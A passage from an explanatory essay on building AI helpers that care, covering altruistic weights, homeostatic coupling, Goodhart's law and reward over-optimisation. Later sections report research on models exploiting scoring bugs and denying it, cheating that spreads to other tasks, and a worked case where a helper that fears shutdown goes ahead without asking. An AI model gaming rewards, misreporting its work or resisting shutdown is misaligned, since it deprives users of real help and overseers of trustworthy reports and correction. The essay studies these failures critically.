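When an agent with a λ of 0.6 met one with a λ of 0, it cooperated while its partner defected. It earned about 0 points a round and its partner about 5, though it would have earned 1 by defecting. In a similar test against a partner that always defected, the agent predicted the defections almost perfectly but still cooperated. A λ of 0.6 is an altruistic weight of 1.5, far above the 0.25 at which an agent starts to cooperate with a known defector.

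Albarracin and colleagues suggest that an agent could adjust λ according to how much its partner seems to care. Such an agent would be harder to exploit but would also care less about anyone who couldn't show concern in return. They are also working on agents whose λ depends on their own resources. If the helper's λ fell with its battery, it would care least about Ana during a power cut.

The opposite test paired agents that could learn about their partners but had a λ of 0. They never cooperated, while pairs with the same ability to learn and a λ of 0.6 cooperated in 95% of rounds. Albarracin and colleagues conclude that prediction and concern are separate components, and that prediction alone doesn't produce cooperation.

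The distinction is sound, but this test was almost certain to produce the result it did. The agents planned only one round ahead. In a single round, a selfish agent earns more by defecting whatever its partner does, so even perfect predictions could not have given these agents a reason to cooperate.

Prediction can matter when agents plan further ahead. An agent with a λ of 0.3 played with a tit-for-tat partner, which copied the agent's previous move. Planning two rounds ahead instead of one raised the agent's cooperation from 47% to 94.7%.

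Even an agent with a λ of 0 should cooperate with this partner. Suppose a selfish agent has just cooperated, so it knows that its partner will cooperate next. If it defects in both of the next two rounds, it earns 5 + 1 = 6. If it cooperates and then defects, it earns 3 + 5 = 8. It therefore cooperates first, and since it makes a new plan every round, it never reaches the planned defection. Albarracin and colleagues acknowledge that patient self-interest may explain some of the cooperation they attribute to λ. Prediction can therefore produce cooperation with someone who can reward or punish the agent, but λ matters when the other can do neither.

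Planning further ahead didn't always help. When both agents had a λ of 0.4, giving one of them a three-round planning horizon lowered cooperation from 52.9% to 46.1%, because cooperating now did little to make the partner cooperate later.

The game also can't show whether an agent is indifferent or hostile. Agents with a negative weight on their partner's outcome defected in every round, compared with 99.9% of rounds for selfish agents.

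### One scale for concern and curiosity

Albarracin and colleagues say that any agent that separates predicting its partner from valuing its partner's outcomes should show the same pattern, whether or not it uses free energy. They argue that active inference adds a common scale, because the agent's preferences, its partner's welfare and the value of information are all parts of expected free energy, so the agent can trade them off directly. Designers of other kinds of learning agent would have to add a curiosity bonus and a concern for others separately.

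The claim is stronger for curiosity than for concern. Information gain follows from the definition of expected free energy, as the robot looking for keys illustrates. The definition doesn't require the agent to include anyone else's score, so the designer still has to add that score and choose λ.

The experiments also make little use of the scale. The agents' preferences are written as probabilities, but the agents choose actions using the payoffs directly, so each G in the formula is an expected payoff with a minus sign. If a designer multiplied every payoff by ten, concern would keep its weight relative to self-interest, but curiosity would have only a tenth of its previous weight. Using the probabilities instead would put preferences in the same units as information, but the designer would still decide how much they count relative to information by choosing how strong to make them. Albarracin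 and colleagues didn't test what the curiosity term does by itself, and say this would need a separate experiment.

A helper that values information for its own sake may also bother people with questions whose answers wouldn't change what it does. It would value asking Ana whether she wants the kitchen as much as asking whether she wants the garden, although only the second answer could lead it to push the box. Unless the model includes how much interruptions annoy Ana, the helper has a reason to keep asking.

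### Another agent's hunger

Albarracin and colleagues point out that their model can show what concern for others does but not where it comes from. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) tested the suggestion that this concern grows out of an agent's own needs, using simulated agents that have to keep their energy up. They based the first test on experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh.

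One agent, the possessor, has food, and the other, the partner, doesn't. Each has either high or low energy, and at each step an agent with high energy has a 10% chance of dropping to low. The possessor can eat, which makes its own energy high, or pass the food, which does the same for its partner. The possessor's deficit, which Yoshida and Man call its drive, is the negative logarithm of how desirable its state is. With a desirability of 0.95 for high energy and 0.05 for low, the deficits are 0.05 and 3.0. Its reward is how much the deficit falls from one step to the next.

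An agent that cares only about its own energy should always eat, since passing food does nothing for it and leaves it at risk of running low. Yoshida and Man compared this agent with one that could also see its partner's energy, one that couldn't see it but shared its partner's deficit, and one that did both. To share the deficit, they changed the formula to

$$D = D_{\text{possessor}} + 0.5\,D_{\text{partner}}$$

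Now, feeding a hungry partner lowers the possessor's total deficit by about 1.5. If only the next step counts, a possessor with high energy should feed a hungry partner, but if both have low energy, the possessor should eat first, because that lowers the total by 2.9.

Agents that only saw their partner's energy rarely passed food, as did agents with no information about it. Agents that shared their partner's energy deficit without seeing it passed food very often, whether or not their partner needed it. Agents that both saw and shared the deficit passed food more selectively, when their partner's energy was low. The same pattern appeared when the agent with the food had to carry it along a corridor, and in a two-dimensional world where either agent could have an accident and be unable to move until the other fed it. In one run, an agent fetched food for its disabled partner, which could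 then move again.

The 0.5 is an altruistic weight applied to deficits instead of payoffs. But basing the reward on changes in a deficit rules out loops like the one where the robot blocks and clears Ana's door for points. An agent that let its partner go hungry in order to feed it would first lose the reward it later gained.

### Reading a face

In these tests the agents could observe their partner's exact energy level. Yoshida and Man then gave each agent an outward expression, five numbers computed from its energy level in the same way for both agents. The possessor learned to infer its energy from its own expression, then applied what it had learned to its partner's expression. This is a simple form of self-other overlap, in which an agent uses the same mechanism to represent itself and another agent.

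The table shows the average number of steps both agents survived in the corridor over 20 runs, with 95% confidence intervals. The untrained version had a random way of reading expressions.

| Possessor | Trained to read expressions | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Sees partner's estimated energy | 342 ± 36 | 295 ± 26 |
| Shares partner's estimated deficit | 2,147 ± 558 | 1,628 ± 795 |
| Does both | 2,812 ± 368 | 1,182 ± 791 |

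Learning to read expressions clearly helped the agents that did both. For those that only shared the deficit, the intervals overlap, so the benefit is uncertain. Yoshida and Man were surprised by how long agents with random readings kept their partners alive, and say they need further experiments to explain it.

The method depends on both agents having the same relation between feeling and expression. This is reasonable for two capuchins. A robot could learn that its status light turns red when its battery is low, but it could not use this to interpret Ana's face.

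### Helping or looking away

An agent that shares another's distress has a reason to end its own discomfort, which it can do by helping or by getting away. Yoshida and Man's experiments couldn't distinguish a motive to help from a motive to escape because the agents had no way to escape the other's distress. The possessor could eat or pass food but couldn't turn away. In the two-dimensional world an agent could walk off, but the program kept adding the partner's deficit to the agent's own.

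Suppose the possessor could close a shutter, and its partner's deficit affected its reward only while it could see the partner. When the partner ran low, closing the shutter would bring the same relief as feeding the partner, about 1.5. But the possessor would need to close the shutter only once, whereas it would have to feed the partner every time the partner ran low, with a one-in-ten chance each time of running low itself. An agent trained on this reward should learn to close the shutter.

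A designer can prevent this by making the agent count its best estimate of the partner's deficit, whether or not it is looking. Closing the shutter would then bring no relief, since the possessor would still count its partner's hunger. If the possessor were unsure of its partner's state, not looking wouldn't reduce the deficit it counts on average either. For example, if it thinks there is a 40% chance that its partner is low, the expected deficit is about 1.2. If it looks, it will find a deficit of 3.0 in 40% of cases and 0.05 in the rest, which also averages about 1.2. Looking is better because it lets the possessor feed its partner when necessary.

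In Albarracin and colleagues' formula, G_other depends on what the agent predicts will happen to its partner. Expected free energy also includes the value of information, which gives the agent a reason to seek it. Together, these features are an advantage over simply passing distress from one agent to another. The approach still depends on an accurate model of the partner, and an agent that could bias its own estimates might lower G_other without helping.

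### Does a vulnerable body lead to care?

Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023) argue that most work on artificial empathy focuses on inferring or displaying emotions, and that machines built this way will tend towards sociopathic behaviour. To prevent this, they propose making machines that are vulnerable themselves and have full empathy. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* develops this idea. An embodied agent is part of the world it acts in, so the world can damage its sensors, its limbs or the program that controls it. It is also mortal, meaning it can reach states from which it can never act again.

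The paper argues that agents may protect others' options in order to protect their own. It also claims that such an agent has no fixed boundary between itself and the world. Other agents that reliably coordinate with it may become part of its model of itself, so that it looks after them as it does its own body. On this account, the helper would have a reason to care about Ana because she was predictable, and perhaps a reason to make her more predictable.

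The paper reports no experiments of its own but cites two kinds of simulation in support. In one, an agent tries to keep its possible actions and states as varied as possible. When the researchers included a pet's states in what the agent tracked, the agent gave up some of its own freedom so that the pet could move around more, although nobody had told it to care about the pet. This suggests how self-expansion might work, but the agent valued variety rather than the pet's wellbeing, so a pet that wanted to sleep would have contributed little to what the agent valued.

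The other is Yoshida and Man's work, which supports the paper less than the paper suggests. Their possessor already had a vulnerable body, but it shared food only after they added the partner's deficit to its own by hand, so its vulnerability didn't produce its concern for the partner.

The result doesn't refute the paper either. The simulation ended for both agents if either stayed low on energy for too long, so an agent rewarded for surviving would have had a selfish reason to feed its partner. But the reward measured only changes in deficit, which add up to almost nothing however long an agent lives, so it gave the possessor no incentive to survive. A fair test would reward agents for surviving as long as possible, make each one's survival depend on the other's, and check whether they share food without any coupling. It could then remove the dependence and check whether the sharing continues.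 Albarracin and colleagues' agents cooperated with no needs to protect, so an agent doesn't have to be vulnerable to act for another's benefit.

Vulnerability may also make a helper harder to stop. When the helper wasn't sure whether Ana wanted her papers thrown out, letting her decide was worth 3.2 and going ahead was worth 2, so it deferred to her. That helper lost nothing if she switched it off. Suppose instead that it gives her payoff a weight of 1 but also loses L itself if switched off. There is a 20% chance that she will stop it, so deferring is worth 3.2 − 0.2L, and if L is above 6, going ahead without asking is better for the helper. The embodiment paper acknowledges that agents motivated to survive might resist shutdown, but argues that powerful agents with no stake in the world may be more dangerous, and that vulnerable ones may accept correction more readily because they share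 our priorities. It offers no experimental evidence for either argument.

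## Why do measures of care fail when they are optimised harder?

A helper that tries to increase Ana's options does her good by opening the garden door. If it then built her a hundred-room house, her empowerment would rise from 1.58 bits to 6.64, but she might well prefer the three rooms she had. Each of the objectives so far is a proxy for care, and a proxy that works for a helper with few possible actions can fail for one that can do almost anything.

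### Four ways a proxy comes apart from its target

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, which often occur together. The simplest is selection on noise, which the paper calls regressional. Suppose the helper estimates how much Ana would value each of many favours, and each estimate is the true value plus a random error. The favour with the highest estimate is probably good, but its estimate is probably also too high. If true values and errors are normally distributed with the same spread, a favour estimated at 3 above average is, on average, worth only 1.5 above average.

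Manheim and Garrabrant say this effect "cannot be avoided" with an inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats it as the easiest kind to beat, because the helper can use Bayes' rule to work out how much to discount its estimates. It doesn't make Ana worse off either, since favours with higher estimates are still better on average.

That reassurance fails if very large errors are common enough. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that the proxy and the goal then become negatively correlated among the highest scores. For example, suppose the estimates are excellent, except that one favour in a thousand is harmful and gets an enormous score by mistake. A helper that picks the highest-scoring of 10 favours will pick a harmful one about 1% of the time, but a helper that chooses from 10,000 will almost always pick a harmful one.

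In the extremal kind, optimisation leads to situations unlike those in which the proxy worked. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that choosing takes Ana effort, so k options are worth log₂ k − 0.1k to her.

| Options | Empowerment (bits) | Worth to Ana |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.58 | 1.28 |
| 14 | 3.81 | 2.41 |
| 41 | 5.36 | 1.26 |
| 59 | 5.88 | −0.02 |
| 100 | 6.64 | −3.36 |

Both columns rise up to 14 options, so a designer who tested the helper in ordinary homes would find nothing wrong. Ana's empowerment keeps rising after that, but from 41 options on she is worse off than with her original three rooms, and from 59 on the effort of choosing outweighs the benefit.

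A measure of care can fail because it leaves out something that mattered little at first. Its relationship to wellbeing can also change abruptly. For example, a helper that has learned that Ana sleeps better in a quiet house does well by turning off the radio and the fan. To make the house any quieter, it would have to silence her phone and the smoke alarm, which could put her in danger.

The causal kind of failure occurs when an agent intervenes on something that is only a sign of the goal. Ana opens her curtains early on days when she feels well. A helper rewarded for open curtains will open them itself, waking her on her bad days. It may do this even if it correctly predicts that opening the curtains won't make her feel better. If the simulation had allowed it, the agents that inferred their partner's hunger from its expression could also have lowered the deficit they perceived by altering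 the expression.

In the adversarial kind, someone else exploits the measure. Suppose the helper attends first to whoever sounds most distressed. Ben learns to groan when he wants his shelves dusted, so Ana, who suffers quietly, has to wait. Manheim and Garrabrant also include cases in which an incentive creates the problem, such as the story that people in colonial India bred cobras because the British authorities paid for dead ones. Similarly, the helper that kept re-blocking a door for points was creating the problem it was rewarded for fixing.

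### What each objective misses

The main objectives have different gaps, so a capable helper would exploit them in different ways.

| Objective | What it measures | What it leaves out | Cheapest way to score well without helping | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serve inferred goals | How well outcomes fit what the person seems to want | Whether the goal is good for her, and how she came to have it | Get her to want something easy to provide | The person, who may not notice |
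| Increase empowerment | How many different outcomes she can bring about | Whether she wants any of them, and the effort of choosing | Give her useless switches | The person, and bystanders who lose options |
| Share other agents' rewards | The scores of the agents it includes | Whatever the scores don't record, and anyone without a score | Raise a partner's score in a way that doesn't benefit the partner | The partner, outsiders, and the agent itself if a partner exploits it |

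The first row describes objectives that designers can build. In an ideal assistance game, the helper can't score well without helping, but if a real helper misinterprets the person's behaviour, the mistake has the same effect as an error in a proxy.

Asking Ana whether she is satisfied wouldn't reveal the first failure, because she would be satisfied by then. It would probably reveal the useless switches, but not what happened to Ben.

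### Why the true reward turns down

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains geometrically when optimising a proxy reward starts to lower the true one. It describes each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later actions counting for less. These numbers place the policy at a point in space, and the points for all possible policies form a solid with flat faces. A reward function is an arrow, and a policy's expected reward is the dot product of its point and that arrow. Training moves the point in the arrow's direction until it reaches a face, and then along the face.

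Suppose a helper has up to eight hours a day for Ana and starts by giving her one hour of repairs and one of conversation. An hour of repairs is worth 2 to her, and an hour of conversation is worth 1. The helper's reward depends on how cheerful she sounds, and gives 1 for an hour of repairs and 2 for an hour of conversation. Written as vectors, Ana's values (2, 1) and the helper's rewards (1, 2) point 37 degrees apart.

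Training at first adds two hours of conversation for every hour of repairs, because that raises the reward fastest. This continues until the helper spends three hours on repairs and five on conversation, which fills the day. By then the value to Ana has risen from 3 to 11. After that, the helper can earn more reward only by replacing repairs with conversation. It ends up talking to her for eight hours, which raises its reward from 13 to 16 and lowers the value to her from 11 to 8.

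If the proxy had given 0.9 for conversation instead of 2, training would have moved along the same limit in the other direction, to eight hours of repairs, worth 16 to Ana. So a modest change in the proxy can decide whether further training helps or harms. More generally, if the angle between the two arrows is below 90 degrees and training starts inside the solid, the true reward rises at first. Each time training reaches a new face, it turns further from the proxy's direction and gains less proxy reward per unit of distance, so the risk of harm grows.

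Karwowski and colleagues also prove when a step is safe. Suppose the designer knows that the angle between the proxy R₁ and the true reward is at most θ. Some true reward that fits this description falls during the step exactly when

$$\frac{\text{gain in proxy reward}}{\text{distance moved}} < \sin(\theta)\,\lVert R_1\rVert$$

where ‖R₁‖ is the length of the proxy's arrow, leaving out any part that no policy can affect. In the example, the right-hand side is 1.34. The first stage of training gains 2.24 per unit of distance, and the second gains only 0.71, so a designer who followed this rule would stop at three hours of repairs and five of conversation.

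In 19.3% of 30,400 experiments in small simulated worlds, the true reward rose and then fell as agents optimised a proxy harder. The proxies were mixtures of the true reward and an unrelated one, so this figure isn't an estimate of how often real proxies fail, but it does show that the effect is common but not inevitable. The effect was milder in agents that planned less far ahead.

### Over-optimisation in language models

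Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect in language models. They used a large reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models to predict its preferences, and then optimised a language model against the smaller reward models. As optimisation continued, the scores the large model gave the language model's outputs rose and then fell.

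One method was to generate n answers and keep the one with the highest proxy score. For this method, the true score followed

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where d is the square root of a standard measure, the KL divergence, of how far the language model's behaviour has moved from where it started. The constants α and β depend on the proxy. The true score therefore peaks at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000 and then tested its predictions at values up to 60,000. They attribute the fall mainly to extremal failure, and think their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately.

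More data about people's preferences allows more optimisation, but only slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) found that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of K, the permitted KL divergence, or of log M, where M is the number of comparisons between answers, whichever is smaller. Doubling the KL divergence that is useful therefore requires roughly squaring the number of comparisons, for example from a thousand to a million, and raises the gain by only about 41%. The formula fitted the paper's experiments closely, but the theory assumes that the qualities of different answers are unrelated. Both studies used a reward model as the true standard, so they leave out any gap between what judges prefer and what is good for people.

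*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar curve in methods that train directly on preferences, so leaving out the reward model doesn't remove the problem.

By 2025, these failures had appeared in leading commercial models. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that got impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in METR's scoring code. They did this even though they could predict that users didn't want it, and they disavowed cheating when asked. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that frontier models scored well on the reward they could observe but did worse on hidden safety objectives, even without training on the tasks. Further reinforcement learning didn't fix this.

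Cheating learned in training also spreads to other tasks. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), researchers trained three models with reinforcement learning and then gave them harder programming problems, where 10% to 14% of the solutions that passed the visible tests were cheats. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Taylor and others in which training on low-stakes cheating led to new kinds of cheating, and sometimes to unrelated harmful behaviour.

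Most of this evidence comes from programming, where someone can eventually check whether the code works. Much of what a helper does for Ana is more like writing a story, which has no correct answer. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), a model trained on a judge's scores became more repetitive, with its repetition score rising from 11.51 to 13.58. Models trained on their own judgements also inserted stray non-English text into their stories.

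### From disappointing to catastrophic

A helper that has passed the peak may still be better than none. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, calls performance detrimental only if it is worse than deploying no agent. The helper that talks to Ana for eight hours isn't detrimental, because she still gets a value of 8. A helper that gives her 41 or more options is detrimental, because she did better with three. How catastrophic an outcome is depends on how far the agent undoes the benefits people had already built up.

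The same researchers argue that very capable agents will tend to cause catastrophes. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), they consider an agent that perfectly maximises a fixed proxy for how good outcomes are. They prove that the proxy can be safe only if the designer has put in at least this much information about what she wants:

$$\frac{1}{p}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(V^{\dagger}\,\|\,\varepsilon\big)$$

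Here p is the highest chance that such an agent could bring about any particular outcome, averaged over the ways the world might be. V† is the lowest acceptable value, and ε is roughly the value of pursuing an arbitrary goal. D compares two biased coins that land heads with these probabilities.

With p at one in a million, V† at 0.5 and ε at 0.001, the bound is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is a manageable amount. Marklund and colleagues expect far more extreme values. They suggest that describing one acceptable outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer would need to describe millions or billions of them because most would turn out to be unattainable. The alarming conclusion therefore depends on these guesses as well as on the theorem.

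The proof also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of another. A second version allows groups of outcomes with equal value, but human judgements generalise much more flexibly. For example, anyone who knows that Ana hates being locked in can infer that she would hate it in any room. The theorem still explains why fixing each failure as it appears may not be enough, since a capable agent can find one that nobody has listed.

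### What the remedies assume and cost

The most direct remedy is to optimise less. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, there is a proxy and a limited degree of optimisation that together do better than uninformed behaviour, however little information the designer provides. The proof doesn't tell the designer how to find that proxy or how far to optimise it.

The results of softer optimisation also depend on what the helper does by default. Suppose it applies the softmax rule to Ana's empowerment, choosing how many options to give her, from 1 to 100, with a probability proportional to the number. On average, the result is worth −0.77 to her, compared with −3.36 if the helper always chooses 100 and 0.20 if it chooses uniformly at random. Staying close to what a thoughtful host would offer would be much safer, but would rule out help that no host has thought of. *Directional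 Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method that restricts training to the kinds of change seen in a clean reference. This delayed cheating on mathematics problems, but such a reference must be available.

Early stopping requires a limit, θ, on how wrong the proxy can be. If the designer underestimates θ, Karwowski and colleagues' rule may allow as much harm as having no rule. If she gets it right, the rule prevents the fall but can give up a lot of value. In the version of the example where the reward gives 0.9 for conversation, the rule stops training when the value to Ana is about 12, although more training would have raised it to 16. In the experiments, early stopping lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. Gao and colleagues found that penalising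 distance from the starting behaviour had much the same effect as stopping early.

A designer can instead make the helper uncertain about its objective and have it choose the action with the best worst case. If the helper thinks each option might burden Ana by anything up to 0.2, it gives her 7 options. If the true figure is 0.1, they are worth 2.11 to her instead of 2.41, a small loss in exchange for protection. But if the helper never considers that choosing might be a burden, its uncertainty about other things doesn't protect her. And if it considers too many possibilities, almost every action will look bad under one of them, and it will do nothing.

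Combining proxies works best when they fail in different situations. Useless switches raise Ana's empowerment without serving her goals, so a helper that must improve both can't rely on them. But a helper that must serve her goals without reducing her options could leave the box where it is and persuade her to want the kitchen. This meets both conditions because empowerment doesn't depend on what she wants. Fixing a known flaw may not work either. In the 2024 study of direct methods, correcting for a preference for long answers didn't stop over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

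People can also correct the helper as it goes along. Gao and colleagues calculate that if designers split reinforcement learning into k rounds and collect new feedback for each, the final true score rises by βd log k, where β is the corresponding constant for reinforcement learning, assuming the constants stay the same in each round. New feedback helps because it covers the unusual behaviour that optimisation has produced, but according to the formula it does not reduce selection on noise. Marklund and colleagues also favour continual correction, including letting the agent ask about outcomes it is unsure of.

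Correction takes people's time, and it works only if they can recognise a failure. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. An agent that can influence the people judging it can also influence their corrections. Ana can tell the helper to stop at fourteen rooms because she feels the effort of choosing, but she can't correct a harm she doesn't notice, and she may not mind a harm to Ben.

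## Is any of this compassion?

Ana can't correct a harm she doesn't notice, but someone who cared about her might notice it first. Whether a machine built by any of these methods would notice it depends on what caring involves. Psychologists and Buddhist writers have described one form of caring, compassion, in detail.

### What compassion includes

Psychologists define compassion in several ways. According to *Dimension‐Specific Attentional Sensitivity in Fears of Compassion*, some treat it as a brief feeling in response to suffering, some as a lasting trait, and some, influenced by Buddhism, as a cultivated way of meeting suffering with mindfulness and equanimity. Paul Gilbert defines it as sensitivity to suffering in oneself and others, with a commitment to try to relieve and prevent it. His paper *Compassion* quotes a review of Buddhist and Western definitions that identified five components: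 recognising suffering, understanding that it is universal, feeling concern for the sufferer, tolerating the distress of witnessing it, and acting or wanting to act to relieve it. No definition explicitly included all five. Gilbert adds that the results of such analyses depend heavily on what researchers put into them.

*Narrative approach to understanding compassion* summarises the Buddhist view of compassion (*karuṇā*) as openness to the suffering of others and a commitment to relieve it. *Contemplative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which proposes building Buddhist ideas into AI, describes *karuṇā* as an orientation towards reducing suffering rather than a particular feeling. On its account, someone who sees that the self is not separate from others spontaneously wishes to address suffering at its root. Compassion also needs wisdom. Someone with "dumb compassion" sacrifices herself for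 others without understanding what causes their distress, or becomes attached to being the helper.

These accounts suggest four things to look for in a machine: noticing suffering, concern for the sufferer's own sake, a motive to relieve the suffering, and the ability to judge what would help. Not every psychological definition mentions judgement, but *Intersections of Compassion, Science, and Spiritual Care in Global Health* quotes one that requires the wisdom to know when and how to act, and *Assessing compassionate abilities* notes that people can be sensitive to distress without knowing what to do.

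### Ana has a migraine

Suppose Ana is lying on the sofa with a migraine. All the doors are open, and she hasn't asked for anything. The table compares the main methods with the four parts of compassion. A method counts as showing concern, in a thin sense of the word, if the other agent's good enters the calculation directly and not just as a means to something else.

| Method | Notices suffering | Concern for her own sake | Motive to relieve it | Judgement about what helps |
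|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic weight | Only as a lower payoff | Yes, if the weight is above zero | The same as for any equal gain | None, since the designer supplies the payoffs |
| Serving inferred goals | Only if it shows in what she does or says | Yes, since her reward is the whole objective | Only if she wants relief | Good about means, none about whether the goal is good for her |
| Empowerment | Only if it limits what she can do | Only for her options | Only to restore options | None about which options matter |
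| Prosocial reward | Only if her score records it | In the reward, perhaps not in the learned policy | Only as a way to raise her score | Whatever training happened to reward |
| Expected free energy with λ | Only if the model of her preferences includes it | Yes, if λ is above zero | The same as for any outcome she prefers | Predicts the results of plans and seeks information |
| Homeostatic coupling | Yes, as a deficit | Unclear, since the agent may only want to end its own deficit | Yes | Helps when needed, if it can see the need |

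Most of the methods do badly in the first column. A helper that infers goals sees Ana lying still, concludes that she wants to lie still, and leaves her alone. She can reach three rooms with or without the migraine, so her empowerment is 1.58 bits either way, and a painkiller doesn't increase it. If the pain kept her from walking, a helper that maximizes empowerment would have a reason to treat it, but only because she couldn't reach the rooms.

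An altruistic weight makes Ana's migraine count, but no more than a missed pleasure of the same size. Suppose the helper can either raise Ana's payoff from −4 to −1 by fetching her medicine or raise Ben's from 5 to 9 by setting up a film. With equal weights on both people, it sets up the film, because Ben's gain of 4 is larger than Ana's gain of 3. A designer could give suffering extra weight by counting every unit below zero twice. Fetching the medicine is then worth 6, so the helper fetches it.

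Adding 10 to everyone's payoff doesn't change the choices of a helper that uses a plain weighted sum, but it lifts Ana above zero, so the second helper goes back to helping Ben. A designer who wants suffering to take priority therefore has to specify the payoff below which someone is suffering, as well as put everyone on a common scale. The fair total of power already gives priority to people with few options, but someone in severe pain may have many.

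### Attempts to aim at suffering

In *Brain-Inspired Affective Empathy Computational Model and Its Application on Altruistic Rescue Task*, Feng, Zeng and Lu (2022) gave a simulated agent something like pain. The agent moved around a grid and predicted its own next position. When it hit a dangerous object, its controls malfunctioned, so a command to go right might send it left. The program treated any gap between predicted and actual position as pain, and the agent turned red. Because the agent could see its own colour, a network of simulated neurons learned to link seeing red with being in pain.

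Feng and colleagues then put this agent in a safe area with a switch that could free a second agent from a dangerous area. When the second agent hit the object and turned red, the first agent's pain neurons fired. The first agent didn't turn red, because some of its neurons responded only to its own actions, which let it tell its own pain from another's. It learned to reach the switch as quickly as possible.

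This agent notices suffering and has a motive to relieve it. But it was rewarded when the pain it shared ended, and Feng and colleagues say that it indirectly helps itself by helping the other. The pain is also all or nothing, because the program set every larger error to the same value. An agent with two injured companions would have no basis for helping the worse-off one first.

*Contemplative Artificial Intelligence* offers a formula for an agent to minimise, which can be rearranged as

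$$F_{\text{care}} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[q(s,w,u)\,\|\,p(s,w,u)\big] - \mathbb{E}_q\big[\ln p(o \mid s,w,\gamma_w)\big]$$

Here q is what the agent believes about its own state s, others' wellbeing w and its plans u, and p is its model of what to expect. The first term is low when its beliefs match its expectations. The second lowers the total when those beliefs explain the observations o well. The parameter γ_w sets how much the agent trusts evidence about others' wellbeing, and the designer sets it high for signs of distress.

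A high γ_w only makes the agent give more weight to distress as evidence, although the paper presents it as a drive to reduce suffering. The agent would try to reduce distress only if p(s, w, u) also assigns high probability to others being well, so that their suffering counts as an error. Otherwise, it would detect Ana's migraine accurately and do nothing about it.

Researchers can also train models for compassion without a formula. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) trained language models on 2,700 synthetic documents that linked the idea of a helpful, harmless and honest assistant with compassion for animals. The models then scored higher on tests of compassionate behaviour, and they kept this gain after ordinary further training. The gain also extended to humans and to novel kinds of being, neither of which appeared in the documents. This transfer suggests that the models learned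 something more general than a rule about animals. But a model that had only learned to write like a compassionate assistant might also do well on such tests.

### What carers do that helpers don't

A helper could notice suffering and still care badly. *Computational Frameworks for Human Care* (Christian, 2025) asks how close AI has come to a caring relationship, and argues that each new way of training machines has changed how they relate to people. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the machine pursues a reward that a person writes, much as a subordinate works for a manager. In inverse reinforcement learning, the machine watches a person, infers her goal and adopts it, like an apprentice. Training on human feedback needs only someone who can recognise what they want. In 2017, researchers used it to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to specify or demonstrate, from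 a few hundred choices between pairs of video clips. But a chatbot trained this way gives the answer that a focus group would most approve of, which may not be what the user needs.

Christian sees considerable progress here, because carers also take on the goals of someone less capable than themselves. He finds the gaps just as striking, and one of them concerns rewards. Parents do use rewards, which can backfire in familiar ways. The economist Joshua Gans paid his daughter a dollar whenever she helped her little brother use the toilet, and found that she was force-feeding him water. But in a family the carer sets the rewards, as a short-term tactic that serves broader aims, whereas a helper trained by reward is, like the daughter, the one being rewarded.

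Another gap is acceptance. In E. M. Forster's 1909 story "The Machine Stops", people live alone in small rooms where a Machine meets their needs, and their society kills infants who look too strong, on the grounds that they would never be happy there. Christian concludes from the story that a carer must accept people as they are. A helper that changed Ana's wishes to suit the help it could offer would also fail to accept her, though less brutally.

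Christian also says that true care must empower people to look after each other and to stop needing care. This is empowerment in the everyday sense, which the measure in bits doesn't capture. Ana has 1.58 bits whether the helper pushes the box aside every evening or fits wheels to it so that she can push it herself. The wheels score higher only if the measure allows for the helper breaking down or leaving.

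Finally, carers sometimes refuse what the other person wants. A machine that serves a compulsive gambler's apparent goals enables the gambling, so Christian considers four grounds on which it could refuse. Carers may have preferences of their own that override the other person's. They may act for her future self, who will be grateful, or for the higher of her conflicting goals. Or some things may be good for her whatever she wants. He doesn't choose between these. Chatbots that refuse to help build a bomb already act on something like the first ground, but those refusals protect other people's preferences, so they are a poor model for refusing Ana whisky out of concern for her.

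Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, suggest that the person should make that decision. They would call the system's refusal consented guidance if Ana had authorised it to hold her to her longer-term aims, and an imposition if the designer had chosen the aims for her. A system that only avoids harm may do nobody much good, and the same is true of a helper that attends only to suffering. Concentrating on preventing harm is still tempting, they explain, because pain is more immediate and universal than the good life, so harm is easier to measure and avoiding it is easier to justify whatever people's values are.

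Help can also damage people's ability to care. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has warned of "human enfeeblement", in which people hand over so much work to machines that they forget how to run their own civilisation. In *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, the philosopher B. Scot Rousse argues that the deeper loss would be the skills through which things come to matter to people. Rousse names four: letting oneself be struck by something before calculating its use, putting a vague concern into words, committing to something without guarantees, and coordinating with others through requests and promises.

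Suppose Ana is uneasy about how the landlord treats Ben. A helper that drafts her complaint saves her an evening, but she may never work out what was bothering her. Rousse illustrates why this matters with the phrase "sexual harassment", which helped women see their mistreatment at work more clearly and organise against it. He calls giving people what they want "catering". He says designers who want to support caring should ask whether a system supports or replaces the user's own work of articulating and committing.

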